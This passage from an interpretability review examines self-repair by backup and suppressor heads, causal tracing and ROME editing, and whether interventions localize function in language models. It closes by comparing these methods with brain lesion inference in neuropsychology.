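Here w is the push towards the right answer. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so neither ablating b nor nudging it slightly changes anything. The same is true of n, which isn't in the formula. Any score based only on a component's activation, its ablation effect and the effect of a small nudge must therefore give b and n the same value. After the primary set is removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes the answer, while ablating n still does nothing.

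The proof is correct, but it covers only perfectly dormant backups and measurements of one component at a time. The real backups in GPT-2 small already contributed a combined 0.57 logits before ablation. The proof also doesn't cover measuring which heads are active together in the intact model, which identified the backups almost as well as the new method did.

Gong and colleagues tested how well the method identifies backup heads by having it rank the 141 heads other than the name movers. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random non-backup, which is 0.5 for guessing. The new method scored 0.941, compared with 0.758 for measuring effects only after removing the name movers and 0.665 for the best of four standard methods that score each head separately in the intact model. The new method's top eight heads included four of the eight documented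 backups.

Ranking heads from the last layer to the first also scores about 0.90 on this test, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. But the method does more than pick out late heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused, the score fell to 0.40.

The labels are also not an independent standard, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups with a similar experiment. A freezing test gives better evidence that the selected heads do the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the method's top eight heads at their usual outputs, so that these eight couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen instead.

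### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components were already opposing the ablated one in the intact model. On this view, ablation removes the signal they were opposing, which reduces their opposition without activating anything.

Ahmad and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed only in whether a stated fact was true, and asked for a verdict of true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, the researchers varied it gradually, using a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between.

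Suppose the core neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, which removes the information about which statement the model is reading. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −4. This is four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation, so the ablation strongly signals "false" instead of removing the signal. The repair that researchers then observe is partly a response to this exaggerated signal.

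For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution E to the correct verdict at each dose and fitted a line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ of a component's response to the core is negative for a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and positive for a relay, which passes the signal on. For one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, γ is −0.73 on true statements and own, the contribution when the signal is gone, is −0.33. The line gives a contribution of −1.06 at the normal dose and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. A deletion study that compared only the contributions at the normal dose and without the signal would record 0.73 logits of compensation, although the neuron works against the correct verdict in both cases.

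Of the 81 later directions the researchers tested (mostly single neurons), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for components in general, because they chose directions whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but a slight curve or joining the neighbouring points predicted the new values better. The test is therefore better evidence for a smooth response than for an exactly straight one. It covers only one task, and the lines stop fitting when the signal goes beyond full reversal.

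The researchers ran the same test on GPT-2 small, using heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the five backups that followed the law had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The seventh, the name mover 10.0, was also a weak counterweight.

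### Testing the two accounts

The two methods classify components differently even when their measurements match. In the table below, the effects are invented, the size of an effect is defined as its square, and the response is linear between the two states.

| Component | Effect with primary signal | Effect without it | Co-ablation score | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | +1.00 | −1.0 |
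| Partly active backup | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.27 | −0.3 |
| Suppressor | −1 | −0.3 | −0.91 | −0.7 |

All three components offset the loss, but co-ablation gives the suppressor a negative score because its effect gets smaller. Co-ablation therefore detects components that do more after the damage but misses those that help by doing less harm.

The first row also shows that a dormant backup can follow the dose law. With own = 1 and γ = −1, its contribution is exactly zero at the normal dose and rises as soon as the signal weakens. The backup in the proof behaves this way if q falls gradually. So a component that is dormant in the intact model need not turn on abruptly when something breaks.

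The accounts differ on how the backups' contributions should change as the name movers weaken. To test this, researchers could turn down all three name movers together in perhaps 20 small steps and record what each backup contributes on every prompt. If backups switch on when the name movers fail, their contributions should stay flat at first and then rise sharply. If the coupling is always active, the contributions should start to change at the first step. Holding head 10.7 at its usual output would keep changes in suppression from affecting later backups.

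The published dose curves favour the account of Ahmad and colleagues, but they are averages over hundreds of prompts, so they don't rule out a backup that switches on abruptly on individual prompts. If the switch happened at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still be a smooth slope. Looking at prompts one at a time could reveal such switches.

Suppressors and backups may also respond to different things. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the name movers, the heads that retrieve the right name, in six Pythia models and found that the backups contributed more. They then left the name movers working but blocked their output from directly reaching the backups and suppressors. The suppressors pushed the name down less, as expected if they respond directly to the retrieved name. The backups hardly changed or contributed slightly less.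 Backups may therefore respond to a wider change in the computation than the loss of direct input from the name movers.

### Repair in larger models

The main aim of Gupta and colleagues was to find out how repair changes with model size. They used the same kind of sentence as Wang and colleagues, and split the result of each ablation into parts:

harm = deficit − suppression release − backup response − normalization

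The deficit is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and the harm is the drop in the logit difference at the output. Suppression release is how much less the suppressors push the right name down. The backup response is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs. Gupta and colleagues chose the ablations so that each model would lose roughly 0.8 logits, and tested them on 2,000 new prompts:

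| Pythia model | Deficit | Suppression release | Backup response | Normalization | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

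After the ablation, the three smaller models favored the right name slightly more strongly than before, while the three larger ones recovered less than half of the loss. The repair came mostly from reduced suppression in the smallest model and almost entirely from backups in the next two. Two models can therefore have the same small ablation effect for different reasons.

This doesn't contradict Lad and colleagues' finding that deeper models tolerate the loss of one layer better, because Gupta and colleagues kept the size of the loss roughly constant.

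The larger models still had working backups. In the 12B model, the net response of the other attention heads was only 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their usual outputs, the harm from the ablation rose by 0.30 logits. Some heads may have reduced the harm while others increased it, so their effects partly cancelled. In the 2.8B model, a similar test increased the harm by 0.84 logits.

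The trend comes from one task, and the study can't separate the effect of model size from that of other differences between training runs. When the researchers stored the retrieval heads' weights with 4 bits of precision, the share of the loss that reached the output also rose overall with size in both the Pythia and OPT families. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its nearly complete repair may be a poor guide to much larger models.

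### Repair and inferences from depth

Only later components and the final normalization can respond to an ablation, so an ablation score depends partly on what comes after the component. Suppose two late heads each contribute 1 logit directly to the answer. If later components restore 70% of the first head's contribution and normalization restores 10% of the second's, ablating the first head lowers the answer's logit by 0.3, and ablating the second lowers it by 0.9. The second head looks three times as important, although both contributed equally to the answer directly in the intact model.

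Self-repair can make late components seem unimportant when they are ablated, as it did with the name movers in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Direct logit attribution has the opposite bias and favours late layers, so the same late head might rank near the top on attribution and near the bottom on ablation. A researcher who finds such a disagreement has reason to check for repair or erasure.

A late head that compensates for an earlier one is not necessarily a backup. Among the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small, layer 10 has one name mover, one negative name mover (a suppressor) and four backups. Layer 11 has one negative name mover and three backups. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether a compensating head is a backup or a suppressor from which of these two layers it is in.

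A suppressor may normally calibrate the model's confidence, as Wang and colleagues suggested for the negative name movers. It would then reduce the penalty for wrong predictions on ordinary text, and would appear to repair the model only when a researcher ablates the signal it suppresses. To test this, researchers would need to remove the suppressor and measure whether the model becomes overconfident, which ablating the name movers can't show.

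A backup name mover may differ from a name mover mainly because it comes later in the model. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups also move names in ordinary text. When they gave the backups the same residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names on the original task too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it removes the signal that would have prompted the others. This doesn't seem to be true of every function, since previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to have later heads that compensate for them.

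## Whether the place where an intervention works is the place of the function

Ablation can miss a component that matters, because backup components may make up for its loss. Patching and editing, by contrast, can change the model's answer at a place that has no special role in producing it. Many researchers still treat a successful intervention as a sign that they have found the right place. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 papers, is organized around locating components before modifying them. The best-studied example is the search for the layers that store facts.

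### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
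3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything that follows.

Later studies often express the result as a fraction:

recovery = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, restoring the state recovers half of the probability that the noise removed. Repeating the restored run for every token at every layer shows which states can recover the answer.

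Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring late states at the end of the prompt recovered much of that loss, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. Recovery also peaked unexpectedly in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring only MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

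They also restored a state while fixing the later MLPs' outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. So the answer depends on how the MLPs in between process the subject.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts. On their account, these MLPs take in a subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. But tracing measures activations in a particular run, and a claim about storage is about weights. To connect the two, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the second matrix W of a single MLP:

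W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and v is the vector that the MLP should now output for it. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes the activations that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts.

Edits at the last token of the subject worked best, and they carried over to rephrased prompts most reliably at layer 18, close to the traced peak. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts. However, ROME finds v by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer. A successful edit therefore shows that a vector written at that layer can control the answer, which could be true even if the old fact came from another layer. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact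 equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 would be weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

The match at layer 18 was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J, and used ROME at nine different layers to replace each right answer with a false one. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

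rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Facts that traced strongly to layer 6 were not easier to rewrite there, as they should have been if tracing finds the layer to edit. The correlation between tracing strength and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

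One weakness of the comparison is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and on neighbouring facts, and when they used other editing methods to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across these variants, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. The gain was largest when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same problem as tracing.

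Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing would then show which layers carry the information during a run, while editing would show where a researcher can change it.

In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL so that the model would name Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, a word related to South Africa first appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored country, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single example, but it suggests that the vector inserted by the edit reaches the output by a different route than the original.

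Causal tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. Benz and colleagues traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. In *Moir* (2026), which still uses causal tracing to choose layers for editing, instruction tuning moved the average peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14.

Average traces can still be useful. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing effects with editing success across layers in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing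 effect had faded. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so faulty tracing probably didn't cause the low correlation in Dream.

These results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues. Suppose one fact traces to layer 3 and another to layer 9, and both are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average of the traces is layer 6, the best layer to edit, even though neither fact traces there. Average traces can suggest a range of layers to try, but Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits directly.

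### Editing random attention heads

Researchers also use edits to support claims about attention heads. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, published in 2025, examined an earlier claim that a small set of heads encodes truthfulness. Following the earlier work, the study trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B to distinguish true from false answers, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

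The original edit adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector is based on the average difference between the head's activations on true and false answers. The model's score was the truthfulness of its answers multiplied by their informativeness, so it couldn't score well with uninformative answers. Editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16 heads, which often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

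But the comparison may have been unfair to the random heads. The fixed vector comes from the same kind of activation data that the study used to select the heads, so it may be a poor edit for a head whose activations don't separate true from false answers well. To find the best edit for any set of heads, the study trained one with an objective that favours true answers over false ones. In each layer, the edit changes the residual stream r to:

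r_new = r + (a · o) · Σ W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads h

The list o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. Training adjusts a, which sets the strength of the edit, and b_h, which sets what the edit writes through head h.

With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did almost as well as a model trained without restricting the edit to particular heads, and so did many of the random sets. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five did as well as the full edit, although none had a high probe accuracy. If that sample is typical, about 200 heads in the model would work on their own.

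A successful edit at the selected heads therefore didn't distinguish them from the alternatives. The edit can supply a signal that the head never produces on its own, and later layers may respond to that signal wherever it enters the residual stream. The selected heads may still help the intact model answer truthfully, and they did have a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, but successful steering can't establish that they help.

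The result covers one behaviour in one model, and the edits were not fully local. The study restricted where an edit could write, but a · o still depends on every head in the layer, so a single-head edit could use information from the other 31 heads. The test would be worth repeating with an edit that also reads only from the chosen head.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) fixed the storage place in advance by training models on personal details of invented people and letting those details change only randomly chosen weights spread across most of the network. It then tested methods meant to make a model forget. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method suppressed the answers almost as well as a method that was given the locations of the chosen weights. But its changes barely distinguished those weights from the others, scoring 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.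 The method with the locations scored 0.915. The experiment doesn't test depth, since the chosen weights didn't belong to any particular layer, but it shows that an intervention can stop a model from giving an answer without targeting the place where the answer is stored.

### A relay from layer 2 to layer 10

Patching has a related problem even when the restored state contains the fact. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" as follows. In layer 2, attention at "Needle" brings in the word "Space", and the MLP there looks up Seattle. Layers 3 to 9 carry this result unchanged. In layer 10, a head copies it from "Needle" to the final word, "of", and nothing reads it from "Needle" again.

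Researchers corrupt both words of the subject and restore one state at a time:

| State restored | At "Needle" | At "of" |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | Fails | Fails |
| After any layer from 2 to 9 | Succeeds | Fails |
| After layer 10 or later | Fails | Succeeds |

Restoring "Needle" after layer 1 fails because "Space" is still corrupted when layer 2 uses it. Restoring it after layer 10 fails because the head has already read the corrupted state. Patching after any layer from 2 to 9 succeeds, although layers 3 to 9 only leave the result unchanged. A researcher who took the middle of this range as the location of the lookup would pick layer 5 or 6.

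The ends of the range are more informative. The last success, at layer 9, indicates that the information moves in the next layer. The first success shows when the complete result becomes available at "Needle", but layer 2 could have copied it there from another word instead of looking it up.

Restoring one MLP's output at a time, instead of the whole stream, would single out layer 2 in this example. But one MLP's output often has too little effect to measure, so Meng and colleagues restored a window of ten neighbouring MLPs together. If each window reaches five layers below its centre, every window centred at layer 7 or below includes layer 2, and restoring it succeeds.

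GPT-2 XL isn't a pure relay of this kind. Holding the MLPs in layers 3 to 9 at their corrupted outputs would make no difference in the example, because they contribute nothing. When the same was done to later MLPs in GPT-2 XL, restoring low-layer states no longer had an effect. That experiment is better evidence for the role of the middle MLPs than the peak in the trace is.

Real models do contain relays. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how a Llama model adds a number of days to a weekday. Patching the starting day at its own position stopped working after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last position. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) notes that patching the whole stream shows only the latest layer at which the patch works, not which heads moved the information. In one of the study's cases, those heads were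 spread over layers 13 to 16.

### When control passes to the answer position

Models often read a proposed answer from a tool or a user before giving their own. For instance, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct value is 127. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) traces how such a value reaches the model's answer.

The experiment used 108 prompts containing a wrong value that Llama-3.1-8B already tended to produce, each matched with a control prompt containing a different value. States from the control run were copied into the original run one layer at a time, either at the position of the proposed value or at the position where the model gives its answer. The outcome measure was the change in the log-odds of the wrong answer over the right one.

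Patches at the proposed value had a large effect in early layers. This effect faded in the upper layers as patches at the answer position became more effective, and the two average curves crossed at 25.25 of 32 layers. As in the relay, the crossing shows where control passes from one position to the other. It does not show that layer 25 weighs the evidence, because the transfer was gradual and happened mostly between layers 20 and 28. Patching the answer position also reversed the model's choice on just 19% of the prompts, whichever layer was patched.

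In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, the curves crossed near layer 29, so the transfer happened at a relative depth similar to Llama's (81% versus 79%). But intervening in Qwen at the same layer numbers as in Llama, 20 to 28, changed the probabilities in the wrong direction.

To find out how the value travels, Kawada and Kellis blocked attention to it while leaving its state intact. Blocking this attention in layers 20 to 28 for all later positions lowered the wrong answer's probability by a factor of about four, while blocking attention to random words from the question had almost no effect. But early layers mattered more in this test. When they blocked attention only from the answer position, layers 20 to 28 mattered more than early layers. This makes sense if early layers spread the value to several words and the answer position collects it later. Which layers matter most therefore depends on which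 connections the experiment cuts.

The original position can even become unimportant. On problems with longer, structured answers, blocking Llama's attention to the proposed value's original position removed only 2.5% of the value's influence, because the model could still attend to later copies.

### What more specific interventions add

A patch can provide evidence about function if different hypotheses predict different answers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) used this approach on stories about what characters believe. The researchers suspected that the final token first holds a pointer to the answer's place in the story and only later holds the answer itself.

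Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story mentions tea and then juice, and the right answer is tea. The researchers copy the final token's state from the second story into the first. If that state contains the answer, the model should say "tea". If it contains a pointer to the first drink, the model should say "beer". In the real experiments, patches at layers 34 to 52 behaved like pointers, and the answer itself was present only after layer 56. Both kinds of patch change the output at the same position, so measuring only whether the output changed would not have distinguished them.

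Researchers can also patch only part of a state. Kawada and Kellis swapped states at the position that matters for the decision, between runs that accepted the proposed value and runs that didn't. Swapping the full state across layers 19 to 30 of Llama lowered acceptance from 47% to zero. Swapping only the part that the Jacobian lens could express in words did nothing, and swapping the rest had the full effect. This suggests that the most readable part of the state didn't carry the decision on these 60 prompts. However, the result depends on how they divided the state. When they used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break states into simpler parts, swapping either the selected features or the remainder produced most of the effect. Partial patches can also mislead by activating a pathway that the intact model doesn't use, as *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*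 points out.

Path-specific interventions change a single connection between components, which helps distinguish the component that sends information from the places that hold it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested how a model updates an internal record in two algebra tasks. In one task, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the measured effect. Cutting matched control connections left the effect intact, restoring the original connection brought it back, and the result held on a separate set of examples. This is strong evidence that the connection carries the update. In the other task, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, although the record was almost as compact. A route of four connections accounted for 68.7%, measured mostly on held-out examples. A function can therefore depend on several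 places even when the information it uses occupies a small part of the stream.

Tests on new kinds of input can show whether an edit changes the source of a fact or only overrides the answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the residual stream and found the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly. They took the MLPs in those layers to be where the model looks up the sport. They then taught three models false sports for some athletes by fine-tuning either these MLPs or components chosen by causal tracing.

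Guo and colleagues trained the edits on prompts that the model had to complete, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. Models with edited lookup MLPs gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with the other methods. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and checked whether the old answers returned for the other half. Up to 63% returned after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Editing random MLPs also worked less well, so the lookup MLPs passed the kind of comparison that the truthfulness heads failed. Their advantage was much smaller when the edits changed the answers for every athlete in a sport at once.

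These results support the claim that the chosen MLPs supply the sport in those three models. They don't provide a rule for finding the right layers elsewhere. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) proposed such a rule for edits that correct AI agents' mistakes, using the depth of the causal peak to predict when a localized edit would succeed. The researchers wrote down their predictions before testing them on other model families, and they failed.

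## What brain lesions show about the function of a brain region

Neurologists were inferring function from location more than a century before anyone ablated part of a language model. They relied mostly on lesions, which are areas of damage left by strokes, injuries or surgery. In a lesion inference, a researcher sees what a patient can no longer do and concludes that the damaged region performs that function in a healthy brain.

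### Broca's patients and Gregory's radio

In April 1861, the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a man named Leborgne, who had said little except the syllable "tan" for 21 years but seemed to understand most of what people told him. Leborgne died a few days later, and Broca found a large area of damage in his left frontal lobe. Leborgne had lost his speech about ten years before his right arm became weak, so Broca reasoned that speech depended on the place where the disease had started. He took this to be the third frontal convolution, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe, because the damage was worst there. Later that year, a second patient who could say only a few words was found to have damage in almost the same place.

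Broca preserved both brains without cutting them open. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues scanned them for *Paul Broca's Historic Cases* (2007) and found that the damage went much deeper than Broca could see. In both brains it reached a bundle of fibres that connects the front of the brain with the back. Damage to this bundle may partly explain why the patients lost their speech, but its effect can't be separated from that of the damaged fold in these two cases. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018), Genon, Reid and colleagues credit Carl Wernicke, who studied language soon after Broca, with the first network view of language, in which a region's contribution depends on the distant regions it connects to.

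The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson objected in 1874 that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. He held that destroyed tissue can explain only what a patient has stopped doing, and that the remaining tissue produces whatever the patient still does, such as repeating "tan".

The psychologist Richard Gregory made a similar argument about machines in *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961). If we remove any one of several resistors from a radio, it may start to howl. The howl is what the rest of the circuit does without that resistor, and it would be wrong to conclude that the resistor's function is to suppress howling. Gregory thought physiologists had made this mistake when they proposed "suppressor regions" in the brain. To interpret the howl, we need to know how the circuit works, which is what the experiment was supposed to tell us.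 (Jonas and Kording later put the point to the test on a simulated microprocessor.)

### Two patients and two tasks

Neuropsychologists made inferences from lesions stricter by comparing several tasks. In a single dissociation, damage to a region impairs one task and spares another. The best-known case is H.M., whose surgeon removed much of his medial temporal lobes, including most of the hippocampus, in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new lasting memories, but he could still repeat a short string of digits about as well as other people.

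A lesion may impair one task and spare another because the spared task is easier. Suppose both tasks use one general resource, and learning needs 80 units of it while repeating digits needs 40. A lesion that cuts the resource from 100 units to 60 would prevent learning but not digit repetition, even though no region is devoted to either task.

A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite pattern. *Independent Functioning of Verbal Memory Stores* (Shallice and Warrington, 1970) describes K.F., a patient with an injury to the left side of the brain. K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned lists of words at a normal rate.

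| Lesion | Repeating digits at once | Learning and later recall |
|---|---|---|
| Medial temporal lobes (H.M.) | Normal | Severely impaired |
| Left parietal and occipital lobes (K.F.) | Severely impaired | Normal |

Learning and repeating digits must depend on at least partly different processes, because damage to a single shared resource can't produce the results in this table. If learning needed more of that resource, any lesion that stopped a patient from repeating digits would also prevent learning, but K.F. could still learn. If repeating digits needed more, any lesion that prevented learning would also stop the patient from repeating digits, but H.M. could still repeat them.

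We need a further inference to conclude that the medial temporal lobes carry out one of these processes and the left parietal lobe the other. If regions x and y carried out the processes, and the lesions only cut the fibres leading into them, the table would look the same, but each process would take place outside the damaged area.

### Objections from connected systems

In *On Imputing Function to Structure from the Behavioural Effects of Brain Lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) examined whether the effects of damaging a brain structure reveal its function. They simulated damage to a network of connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and tracked how activity fell elsewhere. Every standard form of lesion inference, including double dissociation, could easily lead researchers to assign functions to the wrong structures. In a much simpler network,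 they could reliably work out which parts contributed to which behaviour, but only by using knowledge of its connections as well as the lesion effects.

Lesions in real brains also have effects that are hard to reconcile with one function per region. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, discuss cases in which a second lesion restores function lost after the first. When researchers remove the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain, the cat stops responding to things on the opposite side. Removing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, from the other half of the brain can partly restore the responses. A researcher who saw only the second operation might conclude that the colliculus exists to prevent vision, which is the mistake Gregory described.

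Zavaglia and colleagues, who include Hilgetag, conclude that we can strictly infer a region's contribution only by testing every combination of intact and damaged regions. They summarize the results with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Let v(S) be performance when only the regions in S are intact. The value of region i is:

γ_i = average of [v(S with i added) − v(S)] over all orders of adding the regions

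where S contains the regions that come before i in the order. If two regions are redundant, like the two inputs to an OR function, single lesions give both a score of zero. But whichever region comes first in the order raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each region comes first half the time, so each gets a value of 0.5.

The number of combinations makes this difficult in practice. Eight regions per hemisphere give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and Zavaglia and colleagues had 77 patterns of damage for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right. They had to train a model on these patients to predict the scores for all 256, so the accuracy of the values depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

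### A double dissociation without modules

Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) challenged even the idea that a double dissociation reveals separate parts. He studied an artificial neural network that read words aloud by first computing their meaning. One pathway led from the letters to the meaning, and a second, the clean-up pathway, shifted a rough meaning towards the nearest familiar one. Both pathways processed every word.

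Damage to the pathway from the letters impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more. The network had no separate systems for abstract and concrete words, though a neuropsychologist who saw the same pattern in human patients might have inferred them. Plaut had given concrete words many more features of meaning, so the clean-up units could support them better when the signal from the letters was weak. The network therefore relied on those units more for concrete words, which is why losing them impaired concrete words more.

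Lesions of the same size in the same pathway also varied in their effects, depending on which connections they destroyed. Plaut saw this as a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from single patients. Two patients could show opposite patterns because of chance differences between their lesions, and researchers are most likely to publish striking patterns.

In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Shallice, who built the original network with Plaut, had already identified the logical gap. If the mind has separate modules, damage should produce double dissociations. Double dissociations do occur, but they don't prove that the mind has modules, because other kinds of system can produce them too.

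Defenders of the method, such as Max Coltheart, reply that neuropsychologists can use dissociations to study the parts of a cognitive process without saying where those parts are. They treat a double dissociation as evidence rather than proof, and ask critics for a rival model that explains the same patients at least as well. For example, an influential theory when K.F. was studied held that information had to pass through a short-term store to get into long-term memory. If digit span measures the capacity of that store, K.F. should have learned very slowly. K.F. learned at a normal rate, which counts against the theory wherever the injury was.

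I find the defence convincing in this limited form.

 

Young and colleagues' objection is about location, so it doesn't affect the conclusion about K.F. Plaut's network is a harder case. The dissociation there did reflect a real difference between the two pathways, but it would be a mistake to name each pathway after the words that were impaired when it was damaged. Genon and colleagues similarly distinguish a behavioural function, such as remembering episodes, from the operation that a region computes, which may contribute to many behaviours. They list more than 20 functions that researchers have assigned to the hippocampus, from spatial navigation to detecting novelty, and suspect that one operation underlies most of them.

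### Diaschisis, degeneracy and recovery

A lesion can also stop a healthy region from working normally. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this loss of function at a distance **diaschisis** in 1914. Price, Warburton and colleagues (2001) documented it in *Dynamic Diaschisis* by scanning four patients with damage to Broca's area as they looked at words and strings of consonants. In healthy people, a region low in the back of the left temporal lobe responds more to words than to consonant strings. This region was undamaged in all four patients, but its activity fell when they saw words. Another undamaged region, in the middle of the temporal lobe, responded normally. The researchers suggest that the region that responded abnormally depends on input from Broca's area during reading. A reading problem in such a patient could therefore come from tissue that looks healthy on a structural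 scan.

**Degeneracy** means that different structures can do the same job. Maren, Aharonov and Fanselow (1997) found an example in *Neurotoxic Lesions of the Dorsal Hippocampus and Pavlovian Fear Conditioning in Rats*. Rats that had received shocks in a chamber later froze when they returned to it. Destroying part of the hippocampus 1 or 28 days after training greatly reduced the freezing, so the memory seemed to depend on the hippocampus. But rats that lost the same tissue a week before training learned to fear the chamber normally, which on its own would suggest that the hippocampus was irrelevant. Evidently some other structure could support the learning when the hippocampus was damaged from the start.

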